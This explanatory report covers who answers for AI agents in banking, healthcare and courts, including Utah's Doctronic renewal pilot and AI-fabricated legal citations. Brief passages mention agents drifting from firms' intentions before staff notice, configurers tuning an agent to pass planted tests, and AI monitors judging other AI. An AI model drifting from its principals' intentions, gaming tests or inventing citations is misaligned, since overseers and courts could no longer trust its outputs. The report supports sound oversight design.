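The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published in October and updated on 1 December, gives firms examples of good practice and areas for improvement, drawn from the FCA's supervision and from firms that test AI with its help. O'Hanlon (2026) reports in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* that the FCA also wants agents to have clear limits that protect consumers.

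David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, argues in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that the October examples do little to clarify what the regulator expects and that AI exposes a gap in senior managers' accountability. The article discusses the Mills Review, an inquiry led by Sheldon Mills into the long-term effects of AI on retail financial services, which the FCA announced in January 2026.

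An earlier case gives some idea of what "reasonable steps" might mean. In 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many could not use their accounts. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks' financial soundness, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 in 2023. It found that he had not made sure TSB got enough assurance that its main supplier was ready. The regulator expected him to question the supplier's assurances and see that the bank tested them, but not to read the supplier's code.

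The same reasoning applies to an agent that nobody can inspect line by line. Suppose two heads of lending use the same agent, and it makes the same mistake with an applicant's debts. One relied on the 99% accuracy promised in the vendor's brochure. The other had staff test the agent on the bank's applications, learned that it sometimes used old credit reports, and had the bank show applicants the figures before deciding. The second manager also arranged to be told about changes to the model and had the power to stop the agent. Neither could have predicted the individual mistake, but only the second took steps that made harm less likely.

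The standard becomes harder to apply when an agent works across several departments. An agent that takes a loan application, approves it and sends the money may involve the heads of lending, payments and technology. Each might reasonably assume that another was checking how the stages connect. The firm should give one of them responsibility for the whole process, in writing, before the agent starts.

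Vague expectations can also lead managers to ask for a human signature on every action, because they do not know what will count as reasonable and signatures look good in an investigation. If the reviewers approve nearly everything, this gives managers some personal protection but does almost nothing to protect customers. Regulators could discourage it by asking for the results of tests with planted errors instead of counting approvals. Rundle's complaint is therefore partly about safety, but with a detailed checklist, managers might do what it lists and ignore a new risk.

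### AI that monitors AI

Financial authorities have begun to acknowledge the limits of human review. In its draft, the FSB warned that agents could depart from a firm's intentions before staff noticed or could intervene, GMA Network reported. Financial firms gave the Bank of England a similar warning. They would save money if they needed fewer reviewers, but the trials of human reviewers give their warning some support.

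One response is to use more software to monitor AI agents. The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), which brings together market regulators, finalised a supervisory toolkit on 25 May 2026. According to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*, the toolkit reports that some IOSCO member authorities are experimenting with "AI as a judge", in which one AI system assesses another. The Financial Stability Board's draft also allowed for software that monitors agents and alerts people, particularly as a firm's use of AI grows, but it kept firms and individuals accountable even when machines do most of the monitoring.

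A bank that uses an AI judge still needs effective challenge, because someone has to validate the judge too. The second line should choose the judge rather than accept one from the agent's vendor, which has little reason to disclose weaknesses that the two systems share.

### From a money-laundering alert to a decision

The FSB lists money-laundering checks among the common uses of AI in finance. It says firms have reported better accuracy and faster processing in a closely related task, checking customers' identities, but it gives no figures. This section therefore uses an invented case to show how the duties fit together.

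Suppose a British bank's monitoring software raises an alert because a student has received eleven transfers from strangers in a week and sent the money abroad. An AI agent collects the student's account history, looks for links with other customers and writes a summary. If the pattern looks innocent, for example because flatmates are paying their share of the rent, the agent may close the alert. Otherwise it sends the case to an analyst.

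The analyst should check the transactions as well as the summary. British law requires an analyst who suspects money laundering to report it to the bank's nominated officer, who decides whether to inform the National Crime Agency. The nominated officer can commit a crime by failing to pass on a well-founded suspicion. The law gives the reporting decision to a person, so an agent can prepare the case but should not make that decision.

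The bank must also strictly limit what the agent tells the customer. Asking the student what a payment is for may be routine, but telling the student that the bank has reported them can be a criminal offence. The bank should prevent the agent from contacting customers about an open case unless an analyst has approved the message.

The alerts that the agent closes are harder to oversee. The nominated officer never sees them, so responsibility moves from the person who decides individual cases to the managers who let the agent close alerts and set the conditions for doing so. In Britain the nominated officer is often also a senior manager responsible for the bank's money-laundering controls, and may have to answer in that role for a case they never saw.

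Suppose the software raises 10,000 alerts a month. The agent closes 7,000 of them. Analysts investigate the other 3,000 and find 430 that the bank should report. If an analyst would have spent half an hour on each closed alert, the agent saves analysts 3,500 hours. An auditor checks a random sample of 300 closed alerts and finds nothing wrong.

By the rule of three, up to 1% of the closures, or 70 alerts, could still be mistaken. In that case, the agent would have dismissed 70 of 500 suspicious cases, or 14%. The error rate among closed alerts looks small because most alerts are innocent, so the bank should also estimate the share of suspicious cases that the agent misses.

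Comparing the agent's decisions with later events is of limited help, because the authorities may never tell the bank whether a customer it reported was guilty, and a launderer it missed has good reason to stay quiet. Checking whether the agent agrees with the analysts is a weak substitute, since they make mistakes too.

The bank can get better evidence by planting test cases based on confirmed laundering. If the agent closes three of 100 test cases instead of sending them to an analyst, the bank has a direct estimate that it misses about 3% of cases of those kinds. The second line should write the cases and keep them from the team that configures the agent, which might otherwise adjust it to pass the test. The test cannot measure how the agent handles methods that no bank has yet recognised. To look for those, experienced analysts have to spend part of their time reviewing closed alerts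 that seem odd to them.

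## Hospitals and clinics

British law leaves the decision to report a suspected money launderer to a named officer. Medicine reserves far more decisions for particular people, since only someone with the right licence may diagnose an illness or prescribe a drug. An agent that summarises a patient's notes leaves those decisions with the licensed person, but one that orders a test, renews a prescription or phones a patient takes over part of that person's work.

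### Clinician, hospital and device maker

When treatment goes wrong, the clinician answers for their judgement in court and to a licensing board that can revoke their licence. The hospital answers for how it hires, trains and supervises staff and for the equipment it gives them. The maker of a drug or device answers for its design, manufacture and warnings. In most American states the maker can usually meet its duty to warn by informing the doctor, who then decides what to tell the patient. Lawyers call the doctor a "learned intermediary".

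An agent that contacts patients can remove the clinician who acts as intermediary between the vendor and the patient. Suppose a hospital's agent phones people after knee surgery, and one of them mentions a sore calf, which can be a sign of a blood clot. The agent records it as ordinary discomfort, and the surgeon never hears about it. The vendor had warned that the agent sometimes misses clots, but the warning was in a manual that patients don't read. The hospital had bought a product that did well in tests. The surgeon, vendor and hospital each did roughly what the old division of duties required, but no licensed clinician considered the symptom. The hospital can best close this gap by making a named clinician responsible for the agent's questions, for deciding which answers must reach a person, and for regularly reviewing a sample of the calls.

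A pharmacist who sees a doctor's name on a prescription infers that the doctor considered the patient. If an agent issues prescriptions under a protocol the doctor has approved, the name shows only that approval. The pharmacist therefore needs to know whether the doctor considered the patient or only approved the protocol.

### The FDA's line between devices and decision support

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. A 2016 law exempts software that supports clinical decisions if it meets four conditions:

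- it does not analyse medical images or signals from diagnostic devices;
- it displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or a treatment guideline;
- it supports a health professional's decision or makes recommendations to one;
- it lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

A program that looks for fractures on X-rays fails the first condition, so it is a device. A program that suggests a lower dose to a doctor and shows the blood test and guideline behind the suggestion may meet all four conditions. In guidance revised in January 2026, the FDA also said it would generally not enforce device rules against software that recommends a single option when only one is clinically appropriate, provided the software is otherwise exempt.

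The exemption covers recommendations to professionals, so it is hard to apply to an agent that advises patients directly or carries out an order itself. The fourth condition also relies on professionals to check recommendations when they can, and the trials in which doctors were misled give some reason to doubt that they will.

In Utah, an AI system takes part in renewing prescriptions. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene. The state is therefore the system's main supervisor for now. Utah can waive only its own rules, so the system's status under federal law has not changed, and the FDA could still decide to intervene.

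### Utah's agreement with Doctronic

Doctronic offers a free AI health assistant and charges for video visits with doctors. It agreed the terms of the pilot with the state's licensing division and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (OAIP), which can arrange temporary relief from state rules so that companies can test AI products. The terms appear in OAIP's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite the word "draft" in its title. The state announced the pilot on 6 January 2026.

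The licensing division agreed not to treat Doctronic's renewals as unlicensed practice for 12 months, as long as the company kept to the agreement. It also relaxed several rules for telehealth providers, including the duty to keep medical records and make them available to patients. Doctronic must still log every decision point for later review, but that log does not give patients the same access to an account of what happened as medical records would.

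To request a renewal, a patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old prescription label. The agent reads the label and checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national network that holds prescription records. It then asks whether the drug is working and about the patient's condition, side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent medical events. If everything fits the guidelines, it recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't start a new drug or change a dose.

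The list of eligible drugs has about 190 entries, including contraceptives and common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. It excludes controlled substances and injections. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), OAIP says the list also excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the same memorandum proposes requiring recent test results before the agent renews apixaban, a blood thinner, or chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug. Both are on the list, so some of the eligible drugs do need monitoring.

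The agent must refer a case to a doctor if the information conflicts, a newer prescription has a different dose, the case is too complex or the patient may be having a problem with the drug. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point, and pharmacists can send any renewal back to one. The agreement requires Doctronic to tell pharmacists that an AI system produced the renewal, which they could not tell from a doctor's name alone.

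### From 250 patients to a monthly sample

The signed agreement sets out three phases of review.

| Phase | Which renewals | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 patients | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 patients | Every renewal, after the agent has issued it |
| Three | All later patients | 5% to 10% of renewals each month, with a quarterly analysis of referred cases and an annual review |

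In phase one, a human stays in the loop. From phase two onward, the agent acts first, which is the step from A2 to A3 on Liu and Liu's scale.

Sources define the first threshold differently. The agreement sets it at 250 patients in total, but *Utah Launches Nation’s First State-Approved AI Prescription Refill Program* (2026), published by the law firm Hooper Lundy eight days after the launch, gives it as 250 prescriptions in each drug class. According to OAIP's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the state changed the rule. Each group of drugs now moves to phase two separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with OAIP's approval. OAIP does not date the change. It also describes the old threshold as 250 prescriptions, although the agreement counted patients, who may each have several prescriptions.

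The new rule is much stricter. The agreement's drug list has at least nine classes, so if each class is a group, doctors will review at least 2,250 prescriptions before every group can advance. Under the old rule, reviewing renewals for 250 patients who mostly wanted cholesterol tablets could have been enough to allow unsupervised renewals of blood thinners. Even so, by the rule of three, 250 flawless renewals in a group would be compatible with a true error rate of up to 1.2%. That rate may be tolerable for an allergy tablet but is high for a drug that can cause a fatal bleed.

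The sources also conflict about phase two. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that Doctronic will then check 10% of cases. The agreement requires doctors to review all of them, and the state's licensing division told the medical board in April that a clinician would have to review each refill soon after the agent issued it. The agreement's requirement applies unless the state has changed this term too.

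The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure, such as how often doctors agree with the agent, but sets no minimum scores. OAIP has since set a minimum for newer pilots in which AI systems diagnose and treat a few conditions, such as mild acne. In these pilots, two independent doctors must approve every prescription at first. The company can apply to relax this requirement only after at least 95% agreement over hundreds of cases, with no case in which the system missed a condition that should have stopped it.

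### 91% or 97%

In May the state published results from the first five months. The agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. Some reports cite a 91% rate of agreement by doctors with the recommended renewals, and others cite 97%. Both figures come from the state but measure different things.

A doctor reviewed each recommended renewal and agreed with 91% of them. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. A second doctor looked at those cases and, Fierce Healthcare reports, usually thought the renewal was appropriate without the extra information. The 97% figure counts every renewal that at least one of the two doctors accepted. *Doc in a Box* (2026), from the economics blog Marginal Revolution, cites only the 97% figure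 and calls the results "very reasonable".

The table applies the published percentages to 1,000 requests.

| What happened | Requests |
|---|---|
| Agent recommended renewal, and the first doctor agreed | 655 |
| Agent recommended renewal, the first doctor wanted more information, and the second accepted the renewal | 43 |
| Agent recommended renewal, and neither doctor accepted it without more information | 22 |
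| Agent referred the case, and the doctor agreed | 193 |
| Agent referred the case, and the doctor thought this was too cautious | 87 |

The 91% figure better measures what would happen without review, because in ordinary practice one doctor decides. If the agent had acted alone, 65 of the 1,000 patients would have received a drug that the first doctor wanted to withhold until more information arrived. The second opinion could only raise the score, because the second doctor apparently saw only the disputed cases. If the state had required both doctors to agree, the score could not have exceeded 91%. Which score is used would determine whether Doctronic met the 95% standard that OAIP applies to the acne pilot.

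Utah officials said in *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, that reviewers agreed with the agent as often as they agreed with each other. Comparing those two rates would be a fair test, but it requires two doctors to review the same random sample of cases without seeing each other's answers. The published percentages do not come from such a comparison.

Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small, so a difference of a few points could be due to chance. If the 91% came from 100 recommended renewals, the true rate could plausibly be from 84% to 95%. With 1,000, the range would be 89% to 93%.

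The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors. They may have been honest, but their employer needs good figures to reach phase two. They also judged each case on the information the agent had collected. If the agent failed to ask about a new symptom, the reviewer may have agreed with a recommendation that a doctor who had spoken to the patient would have rejected. Automation bias could raise the agreement rate further. OAIP has started an independent evaluation. It should include some patients whom a doctor interviews without seeing the agent's notes.

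Agreement between a doctor and an agent also does not show whether patients did well. About three months after the launch, OAIP reported on its page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that neither Doctronic nor the public had told it of any serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated the risk in cases of disagreement as minor to moderate at most. OAIP did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, and an outside team that attacked the system had found possible weaknesses. A few months is too short to detect many harms, such as kidney damage that a blood test would have caught. The published results also include no comparison group of patients who renewed their prescriptions in the usual way.

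Doctors thought 31% of the referrals were too cautious, and Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more cases. Loosening the threshold would avoid some of the 87 unnecessary referrals in the table, but the system would probably also approve some of the 193 cases that doctors thought it was right to refer. The 91% agreement rate was measured at the old threshold, so the company should measure it again after any such change.

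### Why the medical board objected

On 20 April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. It had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. The board argued that a renewal is a clinical decision, in which the doctor checks that the dose is still right, that the drug still works and that there are no side effects. A patient who keeps renewing without these checks may stay on an outdated treatment for years.

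The state refused the next day. In *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the heads of the licensing division and OAIP replied that a doctor was reviewing every renewal, so the pilot already met the standard of care. They said several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch. They added that the board is advisory and had bypassed the open meetings law by writing outside a public meeting.

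The reply answered the objection to phase one but not the objection to what follows. The American College of Physicians made the second objection in June, when it opposed letting an AI system approve renewals without a doctor reviewing them at the time and taking responsibility for them. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, warned that human review in such pilots becomes occasional instead of continuous.

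OAIP's best argument is that ordinary renewals are often less careful than the board describes. OAIP notes in its memorandum that covering doctors often approve renewals from a queue after a brief look. In most states, including Utah, pharmacists can supply an emergency refill from the dispensing record alone. Many patients also have no regular doctor, including 22% of Utah adults by one estimate, and running out of medicine can cause serious harm. If the alternative to the agent is a rushed approval or no medicine, a careful set of questions may well be an improvement.

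OAIP acknowledges that the comparison is incomplete. A pharmacist may know the customer, and an emergency doctor can examine the patient. The pilot also covers long-term conditions, for which a patient's history matters most. OAIP considered requiring patients to either give access to their full health record or have a free video appointment before renewal. It instead recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to do one of these and record why they decline, because the list already excluded the drugs for which the record matters most. That reasoning is weak for the listed drugs that need blood tests, though OAIP proposed separate safeguards for several of them, including regular doctor visits for patients on blood thinners.

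Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford, writes in *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) that doctors use an expiring prescription as an occasion to call patients in and check on other problems. Patients could lose those visits even if an agent renewed every prescription correctly, and its error rate would not reflect that loss. The requirement to see a clinician after a limited number of renewals protects against this only if the limit is low.

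The dispute changed how the state works with the board. The Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) record one member complaining on 18 June that the discussion had begun with how to do this instead of whether to do it. The board and OAIP have since formed a working group that reviews new proposals. OAIP had about 40 of them. The state also removed two drugs from Doctronic's list: flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills.

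### The name on the prescription

Every renewal carries the name of a licensed doctor, which OAIP presents as a guarantee that a practitioner is accountable for it. The agreement weakens that guarantee, because in it the licensing division promised not to discipline doctors for unprofessional conduct if they were only the named prescriber on a renewal and had no direct contact with the patient. OAIP's published answers describe licensing standards for the responsible professionals as "untouched", which is hard to reconcile with that promise unless the state has since withdrawn it.

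The promise probably matters little in phase one, because the doctor who reviews a renewal takes part in the decision. In the later phases, the agent may renew a prescription before the named doctor has seen it. There is a good argument for not disciplining doctors over decisions they never made, but then the named doctor does not answer to the board for that renewal, and the state should say who does. Either the doctor who approved the protocol or the company's medical director would be a reasonable choice.

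Injured patients can still sue, because the agreement leaves their legal remedies intact. Doctronic tried to limit those remedies in its terms of service. In the version OAIP reviewed in May, the company claimed that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", denied that its services created a doctor–patient relationship, and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. OAIP proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals under the pilot. It now says that companies in its pilots may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm.

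OAIP also requires these companies to buy insurance against claims over AI errors, or to set aside their own money to pay them, before they enrol a patient. The October 2025 agreement has no such clause, so the requirement must come from elsewhere or from a later change. Doctronic says it has a first-of-its-kind malpractice policy for AI, according to Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026). The protection this gives patients depends on the policy's limit and exclusions. One faulty update could affect every patient on a particular drug, and a limit that is ample for a single injury might cover only a small part of the total claims. Self-insurance would be worse in that case, because many claims at once could exhaust the company's money.

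Insurance pays only if someone is liable. Mello told Marketplace that courts have not yet decided whether the company behind an AI system is responsible in the way the doctor who signs normally is.

### Hospitals and developers

Doctronic built the agent and employs the doctors, so the state had one company to bargain with. A hospital that buys an agent has to agree with its vendor, and often indirectly with the developer, on who bears the losses. The head of the Coalition for Health AI, which has members from both sides, has called the result a "standoff".

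Hospitals and developers both have reasonable arguments against accepting full liability. The hospital cannot inspect the model, may not learn of errors at other hospitals and often has to accept updates. The developer does not choose the patients, connect the agent to the hospital's records or decide how many cases a nurse must review in an hour. Either one would be insuring the other's decisions if it accepted full liability, and the developer would be doing so for every hospital it sold to.

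The American Medical Association issued frameworks on clinical authority and liability in October 2026. Its proposed principle for clinical AI is close to placing the loss on whoever could have prevented it at the lowest cost. This suits doctors, who seldom control the design of the systems they use, but it is also sensible for the same reasons as in the case of the misdirected payment. In the example of the sore calf, the vendor would pay if its agent misunderstood a plain description of a clot after passing tests on such descriptions. The hospital would pay if it had removed the question about leg pain to shorten the calls. The surgeon would be responsible only if the warning reached them in time to act on it.

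The two sides will still disagree about who could have prevented a given error, so the principle alone will not end the standoff. They can settle much of this beforehand by specifying in the contract who tests each update, who must report errors and how quickly, and who keeps the logs. When customers cannot negotiate, a vendor may ask for terms like Doctronic's original $200 cap. Patients could not have removed that clause, and a small clinic might not be able to either, so regulators or large groups of hospitals may have to set minimum terms.

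### Oversight after launch

The strictest review of an agent usually comes before and just after launch, although many problems appear later. Mello warns of "scope creep", in which a vendor significantly changes a system that a customer has already accepted, and the changes get less scrutiny than the original system did. Doctronic hopes to add drugs to its list, possibly including injections for diabetes and weight loss.

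Utah's pilots require more ongoing oversight than many hospitals could manage. Doctronic reports to OAIP every month on how many renewals the agent accepted and denied, how often doctors agreed, and what users complained about. OAIP says it verifies the key figures. In the acne pilot and similar pilots, a severe injury or critical failure must be reported to regulators within 24 hours, and doctors then go back to reviewing every case.

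Outsiders can easily misjudge such oversight from documents. In March, Mello criticised the lack of plans for an independent evaluation or for publishing Doctronic's findings. The state had already promised to share findings publicly in its January announcement, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), and by summer it had published the first results and begun an independent evaluation. Similarly, clinicians may have kept checking an AI system even if a published study of its use in a hospital doesn't mention it, because researchers who measure accuracy have little reason to describe a hospital's weekly safety meeting. It is still worth asking the hospital, because one that checks its agent can produce the names of the reviewers, the number of cases they read and the errors they found. If it can't, patients and regulators should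 assume that the checks are not reliable.

The pilot was still in phase one when Fierce Healthcare described it, about seven months after its launch. Its first term ran to October 2026. The agreement allows Doctronic to request one extension of up to 12 months, and OAIP says state law permits two, but no extension is automatic. Utah has also begun to draft general rules for clinical AI.

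## Courts and arbitration

A judgment binds the parties only because the person whose name it carries holds a judicial office. The same text would bind nobody if a lawyer issued it, however skilled the lawyer. If the judge issues it, the judgment takes effect even if an intern or an AI agent wrote every word, much as a renewed prescription in Utah can carry the name of a doctor who never considered the patient.

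### What a court owes the parties

People can expect a court to hear them as well as to decide accurately. Each side's right to be heard includes seeing the evidence and arguments against it and answering them before the judge decides. A bank may refuse a loan and show the applicant its data afterwards, but a court normally may not decide a case before disclosing the evidence.

If an AI tool finds a relevant case that neither side mentioned, the judge should generally let both comment on it. Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026) reports that Anthony Porcelli, a magistrate judge in Florida, used an AI tool during a hearing to research a question that had come up. Lawyers at a hearing can dispute the tool's answer immediately, but they can't if the judge does the same research alone while writing the decision.

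Judges also have to give reasons for most important decisions. The losing side needs the reasons to decide whether to appeal, and the appeal court needs them to find legal mistakes or overlooked evidence. If a judge picks an outcome and has a language model write the reasons, the text may be plausible but leave out what persuaded the judge. The appeal court would then be reviewing reasons other than the ones the judge relied on.

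### Who signs, corrects and faces sanctions

| Use of AI | Who signs | Who can correct an error | Who can face sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lawyer prepares a filing | The lawyer, or a litigant who has no lawyer | The signer, by withdrawing the filing; the opponent or judge can expose the error | The signer, from the court; a lawyer also from a professional body |
| Staff handle cases | Often nobody, for a single check or transcription | Staff, or a judge if someone complains | The employee, from the court as employer |
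| A judge drafts or researches | The judge | The judge, or an appeal court | The judge, through judicial discipline; judges are generally immune from claims for damages |
| A system proposes a decision | The judge or arbitrator who adopts it | That person before signing; afterwards a court, on narrow grounds in arbitration | The judge, as above; an arbitrator may lose future appointments |

If a system issued a decision that no judge or arbitrator had adopted, nobody with authority to decide the case would have signed it.

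Clerical uses of AI already affect tens of thousands of documents. According to InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026), a summary of a Reuters report, three US federal appeals courts use AI to check whether filings meet procedural and technical rules. One of them, the Ninth Circuit, also uses it to turn handwritten filings into readable text. People without lawyers filed 49% of that court's appeals last year.

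Tasks such as transcribing statements and checking filings usually fall outside the EU AI Act's high-risk category, but an error in one can still decide a case. The software might drop the word "not" from a handwritten statement, or wrongly flag an appeal as defective on the last day for filing. The court should keep the original with the transcription and have an employee confirm every rejection, so that a litigant has someone to complain to.

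### Invented cases in filings

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. The case is one of the earliest entries in Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions in which a party relied on false material generated by AI, usually fake citations.

On 10 October 2026 the database listed 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to the legal technology company Vaquill (2026). Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported a total of 712 in late December 2025. The total tripled in less than ten months, growing by about five cases a day, though some additions may be older decisions that Charlotin found later. The database omits fake citations that nobody noticed or that a judge ignored.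 It also can't be used to tell whether lawyers have become more careless, because nobody knows how many filings were written with AI.

Courts can punish a lawyer for a false citation without finding out how the software produced it. In US federal courts, a lawyer who signs a filing affirms that existing law, or a reasonable argument for changing it, supports the claim. If the filing does not meet this standard, the judge can impose a penalty under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. A letter from the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee (Grassley, 2025) gives examples of sanctions: $5,000 for a motion citing eight nonexistent cases, $2,000 for another lawyer's fictitious citations, and a reprimand for three lawyers, whom the judge also removed from the case. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) told the committee that it did not systematically track such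 sanctions nationally.

In June 2025 the English High Court considered a claim against Qatar National Bank in which 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist. The client had done the research with AI, and his solicitor had relied on it without checking. The court referred the solicitor to his regulator and warned that lawyers who file false citations risk contempt proceedings.

Output from specialist legal research tools still needs checking. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites tests in which leading legal tools gave false answers 17% to 33% of the time, although newer versions may do better. It also describes a new state court rule that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate. The rule adds little to a lawyer's existing duty, but it could help people without lawyers, who may not know that a chatbot can invent a case.

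### Two federal orders withdrawn in 2025

On 30 June 2025, Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey issued an opinion in a securities case against the pharmaceutical company CorMedix. Three weeks later, the defendants' lawyers wrote to the court about errors in the opinion. It attributed two statements to the defendants that nobody had accused them of making, quoted words that did not appear in the cited cases, and misstated the outcomes of some of those cases. The judge withdrew the opinion the next day. Neals (2025) explained that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission, against the rules of both the judge's chambers and the law school.

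On 20 July Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi issued a temporary restraining order in a case brought by a teachers' federation. Wingate (2025) said that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft it from public documents in the case. The court replaced the order three days later, after the defendants asked for corrections. Between them, the two orders misquoted state law and mentioned people who had no part in the case, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*.

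Both judges said that drafts normally go through several levels of review, including citation-checking software, but that someone had entered an early draft on the public record before that review. Neither letter says who entered the draft or whether the judge had read it. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use* says the judges had approved the orders. If they approved them unread, that would be a more serious failure than posting the wrong file.

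Neals has since put the oral ban on AI research and drafting in writing and strengthened the review of opinions. Wingate now has a second clerk review every draft, and staff attach a printed copy of each cited case to the final version. A printed copy proves that the case exists, but someone still has to read it to check the quotation and the outcome. Printed cases would not expose the two false statements in the CorMedix opinion, which a reviewer could catch only by checking the parties' documents.

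Courts could also address the cause both judges gave. The filing system could refuse any order without the judge's own electronic approval, and compare hashes to check that the filed text matches the approved text.

The judges took the faulty orders off the public docket so that nobody would rely on them, though the courts keep copies. Grassley complained that the new CorMedix opinion did not mention the old one. Neals pointed to a footnote in which the court said it had "inadvertently issued a preliminary draft opinion", without mentioning AI. Leaving the original on the docket with "withdrawn" stamped on every page would have warned readers just as well and let them see what had gone wrong.

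Grassley argued that judges should meet a higher standard than lawyers because their rulings bind people, but judges are harder to punish. The Senate committee could demand an explanation and publish it, but it cannot fine a judge, and Congress can remove one only by impeachment. Judges investigate complaints about other judges. These arrangements protect courts from political pressure over unpopular rulings, but they also make it more important for judges to explain their errors openly.

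The federal courts' interim guidance of July 2025 cautions against delegating core judicial functions, such as deciding cases, to AI. It recommends that users independently verify all AI output, and it reminds users and those who approve AI use that they are accountable for the work. The guidance is one of 30 recommendations the judiciary's AI task force had prepared by September 2026, according to InternetUA.

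Practice still varies between judges. For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) surveyed a random sample of 502 federal judges. Of the 112 who replied, most used AI at least occasionally. Thomsen, in *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds*, reports that about a third allowed it in their chambers, nearly a quarter had no official policy, and 61% had not been offered training or did not know whether they had been. Judges interested in AI may have been more likely to reply, so use among all federal judges could be lower.

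### When a judge adopts a machine's draft

Judges have long signed opinions drafted by law clerks, and some copy long passages from the winning side's arguments. In *Cojocaru v. British Columbia Women's Hospital* (2013), the trial judge had taken 321 of the judgment's 368 paragraphs almost word for word from the claimants' submissions. The Supreme Court of Canada held that copying alone did not invalidate the judgment. The challenger had to show that a reasonable person would conclude the judge had not considered the issues independently.

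A judge who weighs the evidence and arguments, and would have rejected a machine's draft if they had pointed the other way, has exercised judgment even without writing any of it. Correcting the grammar on every page may not involve any such weighing. Signing the decision makes the judge answerable for it either way, but does not prove that the judge considered the case.

An AI draft carries risks that a clerk's draft usually does not. A judge can ask a clerk why the draft ignores a witness and get an account of how the clerk worked, while a model's answer may have little to do with how it produced the text. Clerks also often start writing after the judge has said how the case should come out. If an AI draft arrives before the judge has decided, automation bias may lead the judge towards the draft's conclusion.

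Writing an opinion also tests the decision. Judges sometimes change their minds because they cannot write a convincing opinion for the result they first preferred. A language model can write a fluent defence of almost any result, so a judge who leaves the writing to it may never discover that the reasons for the decision are weak.

A judge can reduce these risks by reading the parties' documents and writing down the outcome and main reasons before opening the draft. This uses some of the time the draft was supposed to save. It would be excessive for an undisputed claim over an unpaid bill. In a child custody dispute, however, the parents mainly need the judge to consider the case carefully, so saving time on that is a poor reason to use AI.

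Outsiders can rarely check whether a judge did this, because judges' deliberations and drafts are normally confidential. An audit trail would show how long the draft was open and what the judge changed, but publishing it could expose judges to pressure over how they reached a decision. Appeal courts therefore have to rely mainly on the judge's stated reasons, so the judge should be able to defend each one.

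### The AI arbitrator

In arbitration, the parties agree to have a private arbitrator decide their dispute instead of a judge, and courts can enforce the resulting award. The American Arbitration Association launched an AI arbitrator on 3 November 2025, according to the American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). It handles construction disputes between two parties that an arbitrator can decide from documents, without hearing witnesses. The American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* describes the process:

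1. Both parties agree to use the system. If either refuses, they get an ordinary arbitration.
2. They submit their claims and evidence, and check that the AI has summarised their submissions accurately.
3. The AI analyses the evidence, applies the law and drafts a proposed award that cites the documents.
4. A human arbitrator, trained by the association, reviews the draft, revises it where necessary and issues the award.

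The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* adds that parties can validate or edit the AI's analysis of the issues before the human arbitrator evaluates the case. This lets them correct a misunderstanding before the decision, which is an advantage over many ordinary proceedings. Parties often feel that a judge or arbitrator did not properly understand their evidence or arguments, and they usually find out only from the decision (Mayer Brown, 2025).

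The human arbitrator remains responsible for the decision and signs it, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *The AI Arbitrator*. The arbitrator is also usually the last person who can correct a legal mistake, because American courts can set aside an award for reasons such as corruption or serious procedural unfairness, but not normally because the arbitrator misread the law. An arbitrator who approves drafts without much thought would do more damage than a trial judge who did the same, because the judge's decision can be appealed.

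The association advertises cost savings of 35% to 45% and results 20% to 25% faster. Akin's *International Arbitration* reports a projection that a typical case will take 30 to 45 days instead of the usual 60 to 75, which would be 40% to 50% faster. The 20% to 25% figure apparently comes from trials of the system and is the safer estimate.

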